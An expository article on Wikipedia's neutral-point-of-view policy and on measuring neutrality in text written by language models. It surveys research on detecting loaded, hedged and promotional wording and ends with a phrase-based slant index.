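# Neutrality in encyclopedia text written by language models, and how to measure it

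## What an encyclopedia means by neutrality

Neutral point of view (NPOV) is the Wikipedia policy that articles represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly, in proportion and without taking sides. The volunteers who write Wikipedia count it among the site's founding principles. People now also use it to judge text written by language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text on request. These models draft encyclopedia articles, reword sentences in existing ones and, in Grokipedia's case, write a whole encyclopedia. Wikipedia's standard can be applied to their output even though the English Wikipedia has had a rule against model-written text since 2026. Applying it takes some care because "neutral" has a narrower, and in places odder, meaning in the policy than in ordinary speech.

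### The policy and its rules

In *Good Faith Collaboration*, a study of Wikipedia, Joseph Reagle traces the idea to Nupedia, the encyclopedia that Larry Sanger and Jimmy Wales ran before they founded Wikipedia. The two agreed early on a "nonbias" policy. Sanger carried it over to the new site as "Avoid Bias", and a page by Wales called "Neutral point of view" soon replaced it. Sanger disliked the new name because it led people to say "POV" when they meant "biased". Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, dates the first English version to February 2001 and calls it the English Wikipedia's first policy. Other language editions followed, though many of the smaller ones never wrote the principle down. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short common text that those editions could link to. Under this text, as under the English policy, editors could not agree among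 themselves to set neutrality aside.

The English policy turns the principle into rules about text. Five of them do most of the work:

- Do not state opinions as facts. An editor may report that scholars and the public widely regard Shakespeare as one of the greatest authors in English, but may not declare him the greatest.
- Do not state seriously contested claims as facts. Where reliable sources contradict one another, the editor treats the competing claims as opinions.
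- Do not state facts as opinions. The editor writes that the sky is blue, and not that some named author believes it is.
- Avoid judgmental language. Editors neither praise the subject nor run it down in their own words.
- Show how much support each view has. The policy's cautionary example is a sentence that sets Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust beside David Irving's dispute of it, one name against one name, as though opinion were evenly split.

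A companion guideline in Wikipedia's Manual of Style lists "words to watch". Some inflate their subject (legendary, iconic, world-class), and some cast doubt (supposed, purported, so-called). Others, which editors call weasel words, attribute a claim without saying who made it ("some people say", "it is believed"). The list also includes verbs of speech. Writing that a politician "revealed" something implies that it was true, and "claimed" implies that it may not have been, while "said" implies neither. "But" and "despite" are listed because they can suggest a conflict between two statements when the sources report none.

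None of these words is forbidden. "Claim" has an ordinary meaning in law, and the guideline does not apply to quotations. The usual remedy is to replace praise with information. In the guideline's example, an editor replaces a statement that Bob Dylan is a brilliant songwriter with two facts: *Time* put him on its list of the century's most important people, and hundreds of other artists had covered his songs by the mid-1970s. The second version may leave the reader with just as high an opinion of Dylan. A program that only counted watch words would catch a lot of bad prose, but it would also flag many sentences that need no change.

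### Wording and weight

The rule about support for each view differs in kind from the other four. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) divides the policy into two facets, tone and due weight. Tone is a matter of wording, and a reader can often judge it from the sentence alone. For example, "a brilliant songwriter", in the encyclopedia's own voice, breaches the policy in almost any article. Due weight requires that each view receive space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The sentence "Some geologists dispute this account" contains no loaded word, but whether it belongs in the article depends on information outside the sentence: how many geologists dispute the account, where they published, and how much attention the rest of the literature pays them.

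The policy still paraphrases a rule of thumb that Wales offered in 2003. An editor should easily find standard reference texts to cite for a majority view, and prominent adherents to name for the view of a significant minority. A view held by only a tiny minority is left out, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own. The article on the Earth therefore does not directly mention modern belief in a flat Earth. The weight an article gives a view depends on placement, level of detail, images and the juxtaposition of statements, as well as the amount of space.

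The opposite error is false balance, which means presenting a minority or discredited view as if it had equal standing with a well-supported one. The policy calls for presenting both positions when reputable sources disagree and are about equally prominent, but not as a general rule. This differs from the everyday idea that being neutral means staying in the middle.

A neutral article therefore need not sound neutral. Johnson and colleagues describe the goal as "impartial summaries, not impartial content". If the reliable sources on a ruler are damning, a fair summary of them is damning too. Their example is the word "dictator", which may be a slur in one article and an accurate report of the sources in another, so readers sometimes have to check the sources to judge even the wording. The sources don't have to be impartial either. A government's press releases are biased, but they are a reliable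 source for the government's position.

Weight also matters across articles. Coverage of a conflict can be unbalanced even if every article is well balanced, for example when editors have written separate articles about the atrocities of only one side. Johnson and colleagues observe that most quantitative research measures tone alone, because tools for measuring tone are easier to find and need only the text itself. A finding that a text is "neutral" therefore often means only that its wording is neutral.

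(Most of the people behind that guide work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and the foundation's involvement in research on its own site has drawn criticism, for instance in UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025). The distinction between tone and weight does not hang on the foundation's word, though. Anyone can read it off the policy.)

### Puffery, hedging and slant

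Text can depart from neutrality in many ways, but three recur in research on language models. Puffery, or peacock language, is wording that praises or inflates its subject without giving information. Hedging is wording that makes a claim sound less certain, and it is a fault when the sources state the claim with more certainty. Slant is a consistent tilt for or against a person, group or position, through wording, selection or emphasis. Drift is a systematic movement of model-written text in any of these directions.

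An invented example makes the differences concrete. Suppose that every reliable source on the Veldry Dam agrees that it opened in 1962, that it supplies water to about 400,000 people and that its construction displaced 310 residents. Suppose also that the sources spend most of their pages on the water supply and a fair number on the displacement. Here is one sentence in four versions:

- Neutral: "The Veldry Dam opened in 1962 and supplies water to about 400,000 people; its construction displaced 310 residents."
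- Puffed: "The iconic Veldry Dam, a triumph of engineering, opened in 1962 and supplies water to about 400,000 people; its construction displaced 310 residents."
- Hedged: "The Veldry Dam reportedly opened in 1962 and is believed to supply water to about 400,000 people; some sources suggest that its construction displaced 310 residents."
- Slanted: "The Veldry Dam, which opened in 1962, displaced 310 residents."

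The puffed version breaks the rule against judgmental language, and "a triumph of engineering" also states an opinion as a fact. An editor could fix it by deleting five words, without checking a source.

The slanted version breaks the rule of proportion. Every word in it is true and none is loaded, but it leaves out what the sources mostly discuss, and only someone who knows the sources can tell. If the literature on the dam were mostly about the lost village, the same sentence might be about right. A single sentence can only suggest slant, because slant means a tilt that persists.

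The hedged version clearly breaches the policy because it states facts as opinions, though many readers would pick it as the most careful of the four. Editors must state uncontested facts in the encyclopedia's own voice, without wording that makes them look contested. Johnson and colleagues give the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." Nothing in that sentence is false, but a reader who knew no better would think the evidence left the shape of the Earth an open question.

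Hedges are often correct. The Manual of Style accepts "alleged" for a person awaiting trial, and when the sources report uncertainty, a confident sentence misrepresents them as badly as a hedged sentence misrepresents a settled matter. Identifying unwarranted hedges therefore requires knowing how much certainty the sources support, not just counting hedges. Unwarranted hedging falls between puffery and slant, because a reader can sometimes recognize it from common knowledge but at other times has to check the references.

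### Neutrality as a process

Reagle argues that Wikipedia editors understand neutrality less as an end result than as a stance of "dispassionate open-mindedness about knowledge claims" and a way of dealing with conflict. In his view, treating neutrality as something a text has or lacks, as the discussion so far has done, misses this. He quotes Wales, who called neutrality a social concept for helping people get along. Someone who believes that truth is socially constructed and someone who believes that it is correspondence to the facts can write an article together, because they only have to describe the dispute, and neither has to convert the other. Editors call this discipline "writing for the enemy", which means explaining an opposing view well enough that the people who hold it agree you have understood it.

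On this view, a biased edit is not a serious problem, because another editor's correction can be biased the other way and offset it. What matters is the cumulative effect of the edits.

If Reagle is right, a score computed from a text measures what the editing process had produced when the text was copied, not neutrality itself. That may be a decent proxy for a much-edited Wikipedia article, since people with opposing views have had a chance to object. An article that a model wrote in one pass could match the Wikipedia article word for word, and earn the same score, without anyone with an opposing view having read it. The difference would show up later, when a new source appeared or a reader complained.

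The argument has limits, because the policy governs content as well as conduct, and an editor can remove "iconic" without first checking how other editors debated the article. A text score is good evidence of whether a particular rule was broken, but much weaker evidence of neutrality in general. Human editing is also a less reliable standard for comparison than it looks. One editor, commenting under Risker's article, objected that there is no neutral point of view and that consensus often ends up as a vote, with different results on different Wikipedias.

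### The dispute over due weight

Sanger, the best-known critic of the present standard, helped to write the first one. In a March 2000 message that Reagle reproduces, he promised that Nupedia would present every position fairly, including those of "any significant minority of experts". Creationists and Marxists were among his examples. He also said that readers should not be able to tell which view the author favoured.

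Sanger now argues that Wikipedia has given up its original neutrality policy. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he calls for a rule that articles may not take sides on contentious political and religious topics, even where one side dominates academia or the mainstream media. In *Enable competing articles*, he labels the perspective he thinks Wikipedia favours "GASP", for globalist, academic, secular and progressive. He objects most to terms about how much weight views deserve, such as "false balance". Using that term, he writes, means picking winners and losers without regard to how views are distributed in the general population, and so is "the reverse of neutral".

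Defenders of the policy reply that equal space would misstate the evidence. The policy includes a warning taken from the BBC Trust's 2011 guidance on science reporting, that putting an opposing view next to a scientific consensus without considering the view's weight may lead the audience to think the issue is more controversial than it is. Reagle cites a piece of editors' folklore that similarly distinguishes equal respect for all verifiable perspectives from equal coverage of them.

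Sanger and Wikipedia's policy disagree about whose opinions should set the proportions of an article. Sanger thinks the public's views should count. The policy explicitly excludes them, along with the views of Wikipedia's own editors, and counts only what reliable sources have published. Sanger is right that this is not neutral between the public's opinions. The policy defers to published expertise, so articles lean by design where the publications lean, and Johnson and colleagues accept that reliable sources may be biased in which stories they cover and how they cover them. But Sanger's alternative also needs a weighting. To proportion an article to popular belief, editors would have to choose a population, and an article based on opinion in Texas would differ from one based on opinion in Denmark. Sanger's own formula of 2000 counted minorities "of experts", which is already close to due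 weight.

In June 2026 editors banned Sanger from Wikipedia indefinitely. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that they had determined he was calling on followers elsewhere to influence the site's content. Sanger denies this, according to Bandler (2026) in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*.

### A verdict needs a definition

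The following month, in *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia*, Sanger (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 Max, a model from Anthropic, to choose ten culture-war topics, look up the main Wikipedia article on each, read its opening section and "find the two most clearly biased statements it makes". A second prompt produced ten more topics. Sanger called the result damning. Claude was acting both as an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as search or an editing interface, and as a judge model, one that rates or compares texts.

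The prompt did not define bias, and the definition matters a great deal for an entry like the one on intelligent design. Claude objected that Wikipedia calls it a "pseudoscientific argument" in the first sentence, before explaining what its proponents hold. The objection is sound by Sanger's standard, because the article takes a side, but Wikipedia's policy all but requires the sentence, since it tells editors to describe pseudoscientific views clearly as such.

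Other entries on the list would also trouble a defender of the policy. Claude objected that a statement that Christian nationalism "has been noted to bear overlap with white supremacy" doesn't say who noted it. The Manual of Style warns against such vague attribution, but allows it in an opening section if the body of the article says who holds the view. On the Lost Cause of the Confederacy, Claude granted that the underlying scholarship was strong and objected only that Wikipedia's editors don't write as bluntly about ideas they like. That objection alleges a slant across articles, which two sentences from one article cannot establish.

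Sanger's list has no figures for two standard measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that needed flagging, and recall is the share of items needing a flag that received one. If an article has ten faulty sentences and a judge flags twenty, eight of them correctly, the judge's precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. To calculate precision for Sanger's list, somebody would have to decide independently which of the forty or so statements were truly biased, and under which definition. To calculate recall, somebody would have to count the biased statements that Claude left out, and the prompt had capped its answer at two per article.

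The prompt also assumed that there were two to find. Claude could report finding nothing, since it dropped five candidate articles, including those on gun control and cancel culture. But it left those articles out of the numbered list, so the list contains only hits. Sanger also says he went through several rounds with the model, correcting slight errors and holding it "to some standards". He does not report a run that included the policy's text in the prompt and allowed "none" as an answer, which would have been a different test.

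Supplying the definition would not solve every problem. Johnson and colleagues urge caution about using language models to evaluate NPOV at all, partly because nearly every commercial model has been trained on Wikipedia. A model used as a judge may already have learned the encyclopedia habits, good and bad, that it is asked to grade.

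## Detecting loaded and promotional wording in Wikipedia sentences

A program that flags non-neutral wording needs examples to learn from, and Wikipedia's editors have unintentionally supplied them. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, and editors can add a short comment explaining each change. If the comment is "removing POV", the old sentence contains wording the editor thought breached the neutrality policy, and the new sentence contains the editor's replacement. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these pairs.

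Most of the scores in this research date from 2013 to 2021. They come from programs much smaller than current language models, tested on text that people wrote, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector could do today.

### Turning corrections into data

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky set the pattern for later projects in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013). They collected all 2.7 million versions of 7,464 articles whose neutrality editors had formally disputed, and kept the changes whose comment mentioned "POV" or "NPOV". Editors also fix spelling and add links in disputed articles, so the researchers discarded changes longer than five words, changes of fewer than four characters and changes that only added a link. That left 16,819 edits. The experiments used the 2,235 sentences in which the editor had replaced or deleted exactly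 one word.

The comment filter misses many neutrality corrections, since an editor might write "weasel words" or leave the comment blank. The researchers accepted this because they wanted the edits they kept to be real corrections.

A sample of 100 edits contained two broad classes of bias. Framing bias is the use of subjective or one-sided words that reveal the writer's position. Epistemological bias is wording that makes a claim sound more or less believable than it should, often by taking something for granted.

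| Class | Cue | Before | After | Edits per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | One-sided term | forces *liberated* the eastern half of Jerusalem | *captured* | 38 |
| Framing | Subjective intensifier | *fantastic* reproductions | *accurate* reproductions | 19 |
| Epistemological | Entailment | he *murdered* three policemen | *killed* | 25 |
| Epistemological | Assertive verb | Kuypers *claimed* | *stated* | 11 |
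| Epistemological | Hedge | a *possibly* higher standard of living | a higher standard | 4 |
| Epistemological | Factive verb | the first research *revealed* | *indicated* | 3 |

Linguists call verbs like "revealed" factive and verbs like "claimed" assertive; the Manual of Style warns about both because of what they imply about a statement's truth. "Murdered" entails "killed" but adds that the killing was unlawful and planned. (The replacement for "fantastic" is a judgment too, which is a first hint that the "after" sentence is not always neutral.)

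Editors correct epistemological bias both by removing hedges and by adding them. One editor deleted "possibly" from a sentence about the cost of living, while another used "may" to soften a flat prediction about medical innovation. Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on the sources, as Recasens and colleagues point out, but the program's only input is the sentence. Hedges also account for just 4 of the 100 edits, so a detector trained on such data has few examples of the problem to learn from.

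### Finding the one biased word

The researchers then had a program identify the one word an editor had changed in a sentence. The program described each word by a set of features. Most came from linguists' lists of hedges, factive verbs, assertive verbs, words of praise and blame, and strongly or weakly subjective words. Other features recorded the word's grammatical role, whether a listed word appeared within two words of it, and how often editors had already changed that word for neutrality in the same article. A logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, ranked the words by how likely each was to be the one changed.

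The program's top-ranked word was the one the editor had changed in 34% of 230 test sentences. Random guessing would have scored 2%. Lists of positive and negative words alone scored 15%, and Wikipedia's "words to watch" scored 10%, because most of the words that editors changed were not on that list. The program's top three words included the editor's word in 59% of the sentences.

Ten people recruited online judged each of the same sentences, and one commented that the task "was a lot harder than I thought it would be". The most popular answer matched the editor's word 37% of the time, and individual answers matched it 30% of the time. Two people looking at the same sentence agreed in about 41% of cases.

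The scores of 34% for the program and 37% for people measure agreement with one editor's choice, so they don't necessarily show that the program is nearly as good as people at spotting bias. In a sentence saying that some Christians "eschew orthodox theology", both the program and the people picked "eschew", but the editor had changed "orthodox" to "mainstream trinitarian". The edit makes sense to someone who knows why Unitarians might object to "orthodox", but "eschew" is also a reasonable answer, and the test counted it as wrong.

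### The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, scaled the method up and added a harder task, rewriting the sentence. They began with 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 whose comments cited neutrality. They dropped any revision that:

- changed more than one sentence;
- changed fewer than four characters, or more than half the words;
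- consisted mostly of proper nouns;
- fixed spelling or grammar;
- added references or links;
- altered tables or punctuation.

The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus contains about 181,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of an old sentence and its corrected version. The sentences were matched by word overlap, and pairs of very unequal length were discarded. The corpus also includes 385,639 neighboring sentences that the editor left unchanged. Researchers still use it, including to test general-purpose language models.

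The filters are sensible for studying wording, but they remove edits that add a new sentence and cite a source for it, which is how editors usually restore a neglected view to an article. A program trained on the corpus therefore learns about tone but almost nothing about due weight.

The main experiments used only the pairs that differed by a single word, about 54,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The more transparent of the two systems, which the researchers called Modular, works in four steps:

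1. A detector reads the sentence, preceded by a marker for the article's topic. BERT, an early language model, turns each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in that context. The detector combines these with features from the 2013 word lists to give each word *i* a probability *pᵢ* of being biased. In training, the correct answer was 1 if the editor had changed or deleted the word and 0 otherwise.
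2. A separate rewriting module reads a sentence and writes one out word by word, with a mechanism for copying words straight across. The researchers first trained it on the untouched sentences. They shuffled the words slightly, dropped about a quarter of them and had the module restore the original, so that it learned what an ordinary Wikipedia sentence looks like.
3. A link joins the two. The rewriting module holds an internal state *hᵢ* for each word, and the link changes it to *hᵢ* + *pᵢ* · *v*, where *v* is a list of numbers learned in training. If *pᵢ* is close to 0, the state barely changes and the module tends to copy the word. If *pᵢ* is close to 1, the added *v* marks the word for rewriting.
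4. The researchers trained the whole system together, counting mistakes on the editor's new words 1.3 times as heavily as other mistakes. Source and target are so similar that a system could otherwise do well by copying everything.

The second system, Concurrent, uses BERT to read the sentence and a rewriting module to produce a new one, without a separate detector. It wrote more fluently than Modular, but a user can't see which words it treated as biased. With Modular, a user can manually set the probability that each word is biased. In one demonstration, the researchers selected "massacre" in a sentence about the Lapa massacre, and the system changed it to "incident". If the sources call the event a massacre, Wikipedia's neutrality policy would favour the original word.

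Modular's output matched the editor's sentence exactly in 45.8% of cases. That figure understates the system's success, since there is usually more than one acceptable correction. The researchers examined 50 misses and attributed 42% of them to a change different from the editor's. They judged four-fifths of those changes to be valid. If that small sample is representative, about a third of all misses were acceptable and the success rate was nearer 64%. However, a much simpler program that just deleted the word the detector ranked highest matched the editor's sentence in 38% of cases, so much of Modular's 46% came from finding the word to change. The researchers also noticed that their models tended to delete words when a replacement would have been better.

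People also compared the sentences before and after editing, on a scale from −2 to 2. Modular's rewrites lowered perceived bias by 0.47 points, and the Wikipedia editors' own corrections by 0.55. Most readers seem to find these faults small, even when an editor has fixed them.

The detector scored 75.9% at identifying the word an editor had changed, compared with 54.3% for people and 61.7% for a version of the 2013 method retrained on the larger corpus. The detector had learned from about 50,000 editing decisions and the people had not, so its lead shows that it could predict what Wikipedia editors change. Those editors were more experienced than usual, as people with less than a month's experience made 15% of the neutrality corrections but 34% of edits in general. Every test sentence contained a word that an editor had changed, so the test did not measure how often the detector would flag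 a sentence that needed no correction.

### Checking the labels by hand

Measuring false alarms requires a program that judges whole sentences, and correct labels for both biased and neutral sentences. Pant (2020), in *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, trained BERT-based classifiers to judge whole sentences, using the full corpus and its automatic labels. Hube and Fetahu (2018), in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, had people label statements instead and reported a precision of 0.917, meaning that roughly one flag in twelve was wrong. This high precision is hard to interpret because the people who labelled the statements hardly agreed with one another. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *WIKIBIAS*, put their agreement at 0.124, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

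Zhong and colleagues also inspected 499 pairs collected by the usual automatic method and found that about 13% did not involve bias. More than 30% of neutrality revisions contained two or more separate edits, which the one-word experiments had ignored. To address both problems, they had people label 4,099 pairs. Two annotators first aligned each old sentence with its new version, phrase by phrase, to find what had changed. Two others then labelled each change as framing, epistemological, demographic (an assumption about a group, such as "his" for programmers in general) or not bias. Agreement on whether a change involved bias was 0.73.

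In the finished set, 699 of the 4,099 "before" sentences (17%) contained no change that the annotators considered biased, although an editor had corrected each of them citing neutrality. Some of those editors were making other kinds of edits, and some may have seen a problem that the annotators missed.

The best classifier sorted sentences into biased and neutral with 73% accuracy, where calling everything neutral would have scored about 60%. The annotators reached 93%, but they could see the correction, while the classifier saw only a single sentence. The earlier experiments showed that people who see only the sentence do far worse. Knowing that an editor replaced "in order to" with "which could help" makes it fairly easy to see that the first phrase presupposed success.

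These programs were also much better at finding loaded words (framing bias) than misplaced certainty or doubt (epistemological bias). F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either is low. The model with the best average across bias types had an F1 of 0.61 for framing bias and 0.27 for epistemological bias.

Rewriting sentences to make them neutral was also difficult. An automatic classifier rated 75% of BART's rewrites as neutral, compared with 51% for Modular, an older model that had learned only one-word edits. The classifier rated only 81% of the editors' own corrected sentences as neutral, so a model that imitated the editors perfectly would not have scored 100%. In one case, BART introduced a bias by changing "himself or herself" to "himself".

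### One sentence, two methods

A sentence from Pryzant and colleagues' test data shows what a trained classifier adds to a word list. It describes a boxer's "dominant performance" and his "magnificent seventh-round knockout win". A list of words of praise that included both adjectives would flag both. Modular deleted "magnificent" and left "dominant" alone, exactly as the Wikipedia editor had. In another sentence, about Jewish history and "other dominant peoples", the same system deleted "dominant". A list gives one answer for "dominant" wherever it appears, while the trained system had picked up that in boxing the word may just describe the fight. (The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often it works.)

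Quotations are harder for both methods. *Detection of Puffery on the English Wikipedia* (Bertsch and Bethard, 2021) gives an example of praise that the policy allows, a cited sentence reporting that *Time* called Bob Dylan "master poet, caustic social critic and intrepid, guiding spirit of the counterculture generation". Nobody has published the result of running a detector on this sentence, but a list of positive and negative words would flag "master", "intrepid" and "caustic" if it contained them. A detector that has to name the most suspicious word in every sentence would probably choose one of the same three. Both would be wrong, because the sentence attributes the praise to *Time*, and deleting "intrepid" would misquote the magazine.

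If a program skipped everything inside quotation marks, a publicist could fill an article with quotes from glowing reviews and pass the check. An editor would then have to object that the article gives the praise undue weight.

### Puffery

Editors can mark a sentence with a "peacock" or "puffery" tag, and Bertsch and Bethard collected 284 sentences marked that way. Finding sentences without puffery was harder, because Wikipedia has no tag for them. Bertsch and Bethard tried three sources, and for each one trained a simple classifier whose only input was which words a sentence contained.

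| Source of the "clean" sentences | F1 | Words the classifier treated as signs of puffery |
|---|---|---|
| The same article | 0.542 | most, dr, very, famous |
| A random article | 0.780 | school, training, diving, film |
| An article on a similar subject | 0.658 | great, successful, impressive |

The random articles gave the best score, but only because the classifier had learned that editors tag articles about schools and films more often than others. It had learned little about praise. Sentences from the same article were also a poor source, because many contained phrases such as "widely acclaimed" that no one had tagged. Bertsch and Bethard chose the third source despite its lower score.

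The finding about untagged sentences is also relevant to the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. Its "neutral" sentences were adjacent to corrected ones, and an editor's fixing one sentence does not necessarily mean they judged the next one neutral. The rewriting module learned what normal Wikipedia prose looks like from these "neutral" sentences.

The puffery project trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. Using only the words of each sentence, the model reached a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.85. It wrongly flagged sentences that were positive but factual and sourced. The researchers then inserted a marker wherever the article had a citation, and precision rose to 0.94 and recall to 0.99, for an F1 of 0.963. Only this version correctly classified a sentence about a paint company whose colour names, such as Elephant's Breath, had become talking points. The cited article discussed the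 names at length.

The model could detect only that a citation was present, not what the source said. The researchers acknowledge that adding an irrelevant citation to a puffed sentence could probably make the model misclassify it. The test set had only 57 sentences, so a single extra mistake would move precision or recall by about three points.

The larger problem is that half of the sentences in the data were puffery, while very few are in Wikipedia as a whole. At face value, the scores imply that the model flagged about 7% of clean sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of Wikipedia sentences are puffery. In a sample of 10,000, the same model would catch 99 of the 100 puffed sentences but also flag about 660 of the 9,900 clean ones, so its precision would be 13%.

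Wikipedia's rules don't allow bots to make changes on subjective matters, so the tool Bertsch and Bethard built only listed pages for people to review. Every hour, it took the 1,000 most recently edited pages, checked 15 random sentences from each with a smaller model (F1 0.899), and listed a page only if the model classified more than half of them as puffery. This threshold reduces false alarms, but it also means a page with just one paragraph of puffery would usually not be listed.

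### What happens after a correction

Word lists perform poorly on single sentences, but they can still help measure trends. In *Mind Your POV*, Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018) used ten lists, including the "words to watch", to test whether Wikipedia's neutrality tags work. These tags are banners at the top of an article saying that editors dispute its neutrality.

For each article they calculated what share of its words appeared on each list in the 40 versions before the tag and the 40 after it. They then fitted this equation:

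Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ

Y is the share of listed words, T is time, and X is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the tag, β₂ is the sudden jump at the tag, and β₃ is the change in slope after it. The researchers expected a lasting banner to have a gradual effect, so they looked at β₃.

The slope turned downward for every list except factive verbs, which had only 27 terms. After 40 further versions, "words to watch" had fallen by 5.4%, positive words by 7.7% and strongly subjective words by 8.7%. Hedges, the count of which includes both warranted and unwarranted uses, fell by 3.9%.

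The result is good evidence that wording improved while a tag was up, but weaker evidence that the tag caused the improvement, because the study had no comparison group of similar articles without tags and included only articles whose disputes remained open in early 2013. Errors in the word lists matter less here than they would in judging a single sentence. A list that wrongly counts "claim" in legal contexts will do so both before and after the tag, so most of the error cancels out when the two are compared.

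Pavalanathan and colleagues also followed 4,378 editors whose text had been corrected for neutrality, comparing each editor's 40 contributions before the correction with the 40 after it. The editors used fewer positive, negative, strongly subjective and weakly subjective words afterwards, with the largest drop, 13.5%, in negative words. The other six word lists, including hedges and "words to watch", showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that correction improves articles but does little to change how individuals write. That is slightly too pessimistic, given that four of the ten lists showed declines. Many of these editors may never have known about the correction, because Wikipedia did not notify them directly. The contrast between articles and editors fits Reagle's view that neutrality comes from the process and not from the individual contributor.

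### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

More recent detectors are mostly designed for other kinds of text. *To Bias or Not to Bias* (2025) presents a sentence-level detector for news. *Hype or not?* (2025) studies promotional adjectives in texts from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health, especially adjectives that advertise novelty. Annotators followed written guidelines to decide whether each adjective was hype, and the researchers report that this required knowing the field and the date. "Novel" may be a plain description in the year of a discovery and hype ten years later. Words like "leading" and "latest" pose the same difficulty in an encyclopedia.

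*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) presents an open toolkit built on Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The toolkit marks each biased phrase, names the type of bias, rates its severity, explains the decision and suggests a replacement. Radwan and colleagues tested it on 350 news samples, half of them biased. The smaller model caught 85% of the biased words and the larger one 71%, but GPT-4o mini, another language model, rated the larger one better at leaving unbiased text alone (4.44 against 3.97 out of 5). The choice between them depends on whether missed bias or needless edits would do more harm. Radwan and colleagues describe the toolkit as an assistant to a human reviewer and say it would need retraining for a new domain.

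Johnson and colleagues consider classifiers trained on editors' corrections a good fit for judging tone within Wikipedia, but advise against using them to compare Wikipedia with outside text without first checking that they work on that text. A difference in score may only reflect a difference in house style. The Wikimedia Foundation's Tone Check, which warns editors about wording as they write, also operates within Wikipedia.

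Text written by language models poses a similar problem even when it appears on Wikipedia. The Neutrality Corpus stops in 2019 and WikiBias at the start of 2021, before people used chatbots to draft articles. A classifier trained on those pairs has learned from examples of how people overpraise and insinuate, and its error rate on text written by models will be unknown until somebody labels new examples. In the related task of telling machine-written text from human text, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) found in *TSM-Bench* that detectors were 10–40% less accurate on the specific jobs that editors give to models, such as summarizing or rewording, than earlier tests had suggested.

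The project also trained new neutrality classifiers in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and used them to help choose a prompt for rewording biased sentences with GPT-4o mini. The best prompt brought the reworded sentences much closer to the editors' own corrections than a bare instruction did, raising a measure of word overlap from 0.34 to 0.55. The share of sentences that the English classifier accepted as neutral rose only from 90% to 91%.

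## Measuring slant and weight across whole articles

A detector that reads one sentence at a time can pass every sentence of an article that is slanted as a whole. Take the invented Veldry Dam again, and suppose that its sources also cover a dispute over whether the 310 displaced residents received fair compensation. A writer who disliked the dam could tilt the article in four ways without using a loaded word or stating anything false:

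- Selection: describe the residents' lawsuit and leave out the settlement.
- Order: open with the lawsuit and put the water supply in the last section.
- Space: give the lawsuit six paragraphs and the water supply one.
- Choice of sources: quote accurately, but only from the residents' association.

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), a paper on political news, defines bias through praise and blame separately from bias through selective coverage, such as highlighting one side's scandals while playing down the other side's comparable ones. To detect selective coverage, a researcher needs to know what the writer could have included. Most researchers have avoided this problem by comparing an article's vocabulary with that of known partisans, which requires only the article and a list of phrases. Comparing the article with the literature on its subject would be closer to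 Wikipedia's policy, but it would take far more work.

### The phrase-based slant index

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, devised the best-known vocabulary method to study American newspapers. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats, talking about the same tax, said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative *Washington Times* only 1.3 times as often. The index extends this comparison to 1,000 phrases:

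1. Gentzkow and Shapiro counted the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record and dropped those that newspapers use very rarely or all the time. From the rest they kept the 1,000 that best separated the parties on a chi-squared test. (A simple ratio would have favoured phrases that one party had used once and the other never.)
2. For each legislator they calculated *f*, a phrase's share of all that legislator's uses of the 1,000 phrases. Their measure of the legislator's ideology, *y*, was George W. Bush's share of the 2004 two-party vote in the legislator's district or state.
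3. For each phrase they fitted a straight line, *f* = *a* + *b* · *y*. The slope *b* is positive if legislators from more Republican places use the phrase more.
4. For each newspaper they calculated *f* in the same way and worked backwards to the ideology that fits best:

slant = Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) / Σ *b*²

If a newspaper used every phrase exactly as a legislator with ideology *y* would, each *f* − *a* would equal *b* · *y*, and the formula would return *y*. Real texts never match exactly, so the formula returns the *y* that minimizes the sum of squared errors, with the most weight on phrases with steep slopes.

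Suppose the list has only three phrases, and an article uses "estate tax" 10 times, "minimum wage" 6 times and "death tax" 4 times. With invented values for *a* and *b*, the calculation is:

| Phrase | *a* | *b* | *f* | *b*(*f* − *a*) | *b*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| estate tax | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| minimum wage | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
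| Sum | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

The slant is 0.24 / 0.98, or about 0.24. The article's phrasing resembles that of a legislator whose district gave Bush 24% of the vote.

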